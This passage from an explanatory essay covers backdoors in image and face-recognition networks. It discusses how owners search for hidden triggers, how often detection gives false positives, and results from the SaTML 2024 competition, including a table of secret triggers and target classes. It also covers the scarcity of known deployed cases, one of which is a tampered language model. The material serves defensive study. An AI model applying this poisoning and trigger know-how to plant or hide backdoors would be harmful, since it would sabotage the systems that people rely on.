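The single-accessory figures come from 50 networks, so the first gap is 37 networks against 28. Adding irrelevant objects hurt the brute-force search more, which matters because a real owner wouldn't know which objects to include. The 50 accessories included a similar item for every real trigger but no tattoos or earrings, so a search limited to them couldn't identify a tattoo or earring as the trigger.

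The guided search found a working trigger more often than it found the attacker's own object. In 92% of the single-accessory networks, its best candidate made the network classify more than 80% of faces as the target. Some of these candidates were objects the attacker hadn't meant to use, but an owner could still show them to a colleague as proof that something is wrong with the model, even if he couldn't tell the guards which accessory to look for.

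These searches start from the target's name, which accidental activations could reveal because the errors concentrate on one label. Without that hint, the owner has to repeat the search for every name. When Raj and colleagues did this, they detected 94% of the backdoored networks and found the right target 90% of the time. But about half of the clean networks also had some accessory that made them identify most faces as the same person. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, a positive result would raise the probability of a backdoor only to about one in 530.

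Knowing the name in advance should make a positive result more convincing. If half of clean networks have at least one suspicious name among 1,283, and all names are equally likely to be suspicious, a particular name will be suspicious in only about one clean network in 1,850. However, accidental errors aren't spread randomly across names. If a clean network tended to label anyone in sunglasses "Carl", that bias would lead both to complaints about Carl and to a search result showing that sunglasses turn faces into Carl.

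Comparison with an unattacked network helps to separate the two. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), five teams tried to name four secret object triggers in a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Afterwards the organisers revealed only the triggers, so the teams seem to have known the target classes already.

| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Teams that named it |
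|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

The backdoors were weak, but the teams made 15 correct guesses out of 20. Several of the wrong guesses were things an ordinary network would associate with the target. One team guessed a barrel for the drum and boxing gloves for the punching bag, and another guessed a basket for the drum.

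The two teams that named all four triggers both compared the network with one that had no backdoor. One of them, Nicolson, took a list of words for everyday things and calculated how strongly each thing pushed the network towards the target class. He then ranked the words by how much stronger the push was than in a normal ImageNet network. Boxing gloves should push both networks towards "punching bag" and so drop down the list, while a potted plant pushes only the backdoored one. The owner of a standard ImageNet model can download an unattacked network for this comparison, but a company that trains one face-recognition model on its own poisoned photographs has nothing to compare it with.

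People without such expertise do worse. The competition reused the network from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), a benchmark that uses triggers people can see because it tests tools for helping humans oversee models. Casper and colleagues report that crowdworkers looking at the output of the best earlier tool picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. One competition entry beat that record. These workers also knew there was a trigger to find, whereas a model owner who has received a few odd complaints doesn't.

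Finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, and they warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. An owner who still has the training data can delete the poisoned pictures and train a new model, but one who bought the model may have to replace it.

### Evidence from deployed systems

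If accidental activation often exposed backdoors, some deployed models should have been caught that way. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen "in the wild", meaning in systems that people use. Researchers ran the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. According to their review, most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple poisoning attempts.

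In the incidents the review lists, researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one, spammers tried to shift the boundaries of Gmail's filter, and an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of models by altering code, though little about that case is public. The review mentions no image backdoor in a deployed system, and no backdoor of any kind that was discovered because it fired by accident.

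Reese and colleagues add that this doesn't guarantee safety, and the arithmetic supports them. If a detector that catches half of all backdoors found none in 1,000 models, up to about 0.6% of models could still have one, by the same reasoning as for small tests of false triggers. A scan of public repositories also misses the face-recognition models that companies train on their own staff and never publish.

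Accidental firings could happen for years without appearing in the public record. If each of the four steps has even odds, there is about a 52% chance that ten backdoored models in use would all remain undiscovered. An owner who blames the training data won't report an attack, and one who finds a backdoor may prefer to replace the model quietly.

The lack of known cases could also mean that hardly anyone plants image backdoors. Attackers have easier methods. Reese and colleagues describe malicious models in a public repository, some of which could run harmful code on a user's computer without a trigger. Without an estimate of how many backdoored image models are in use, we can't tell from the lack of known cases whether accidental activation exposes them.
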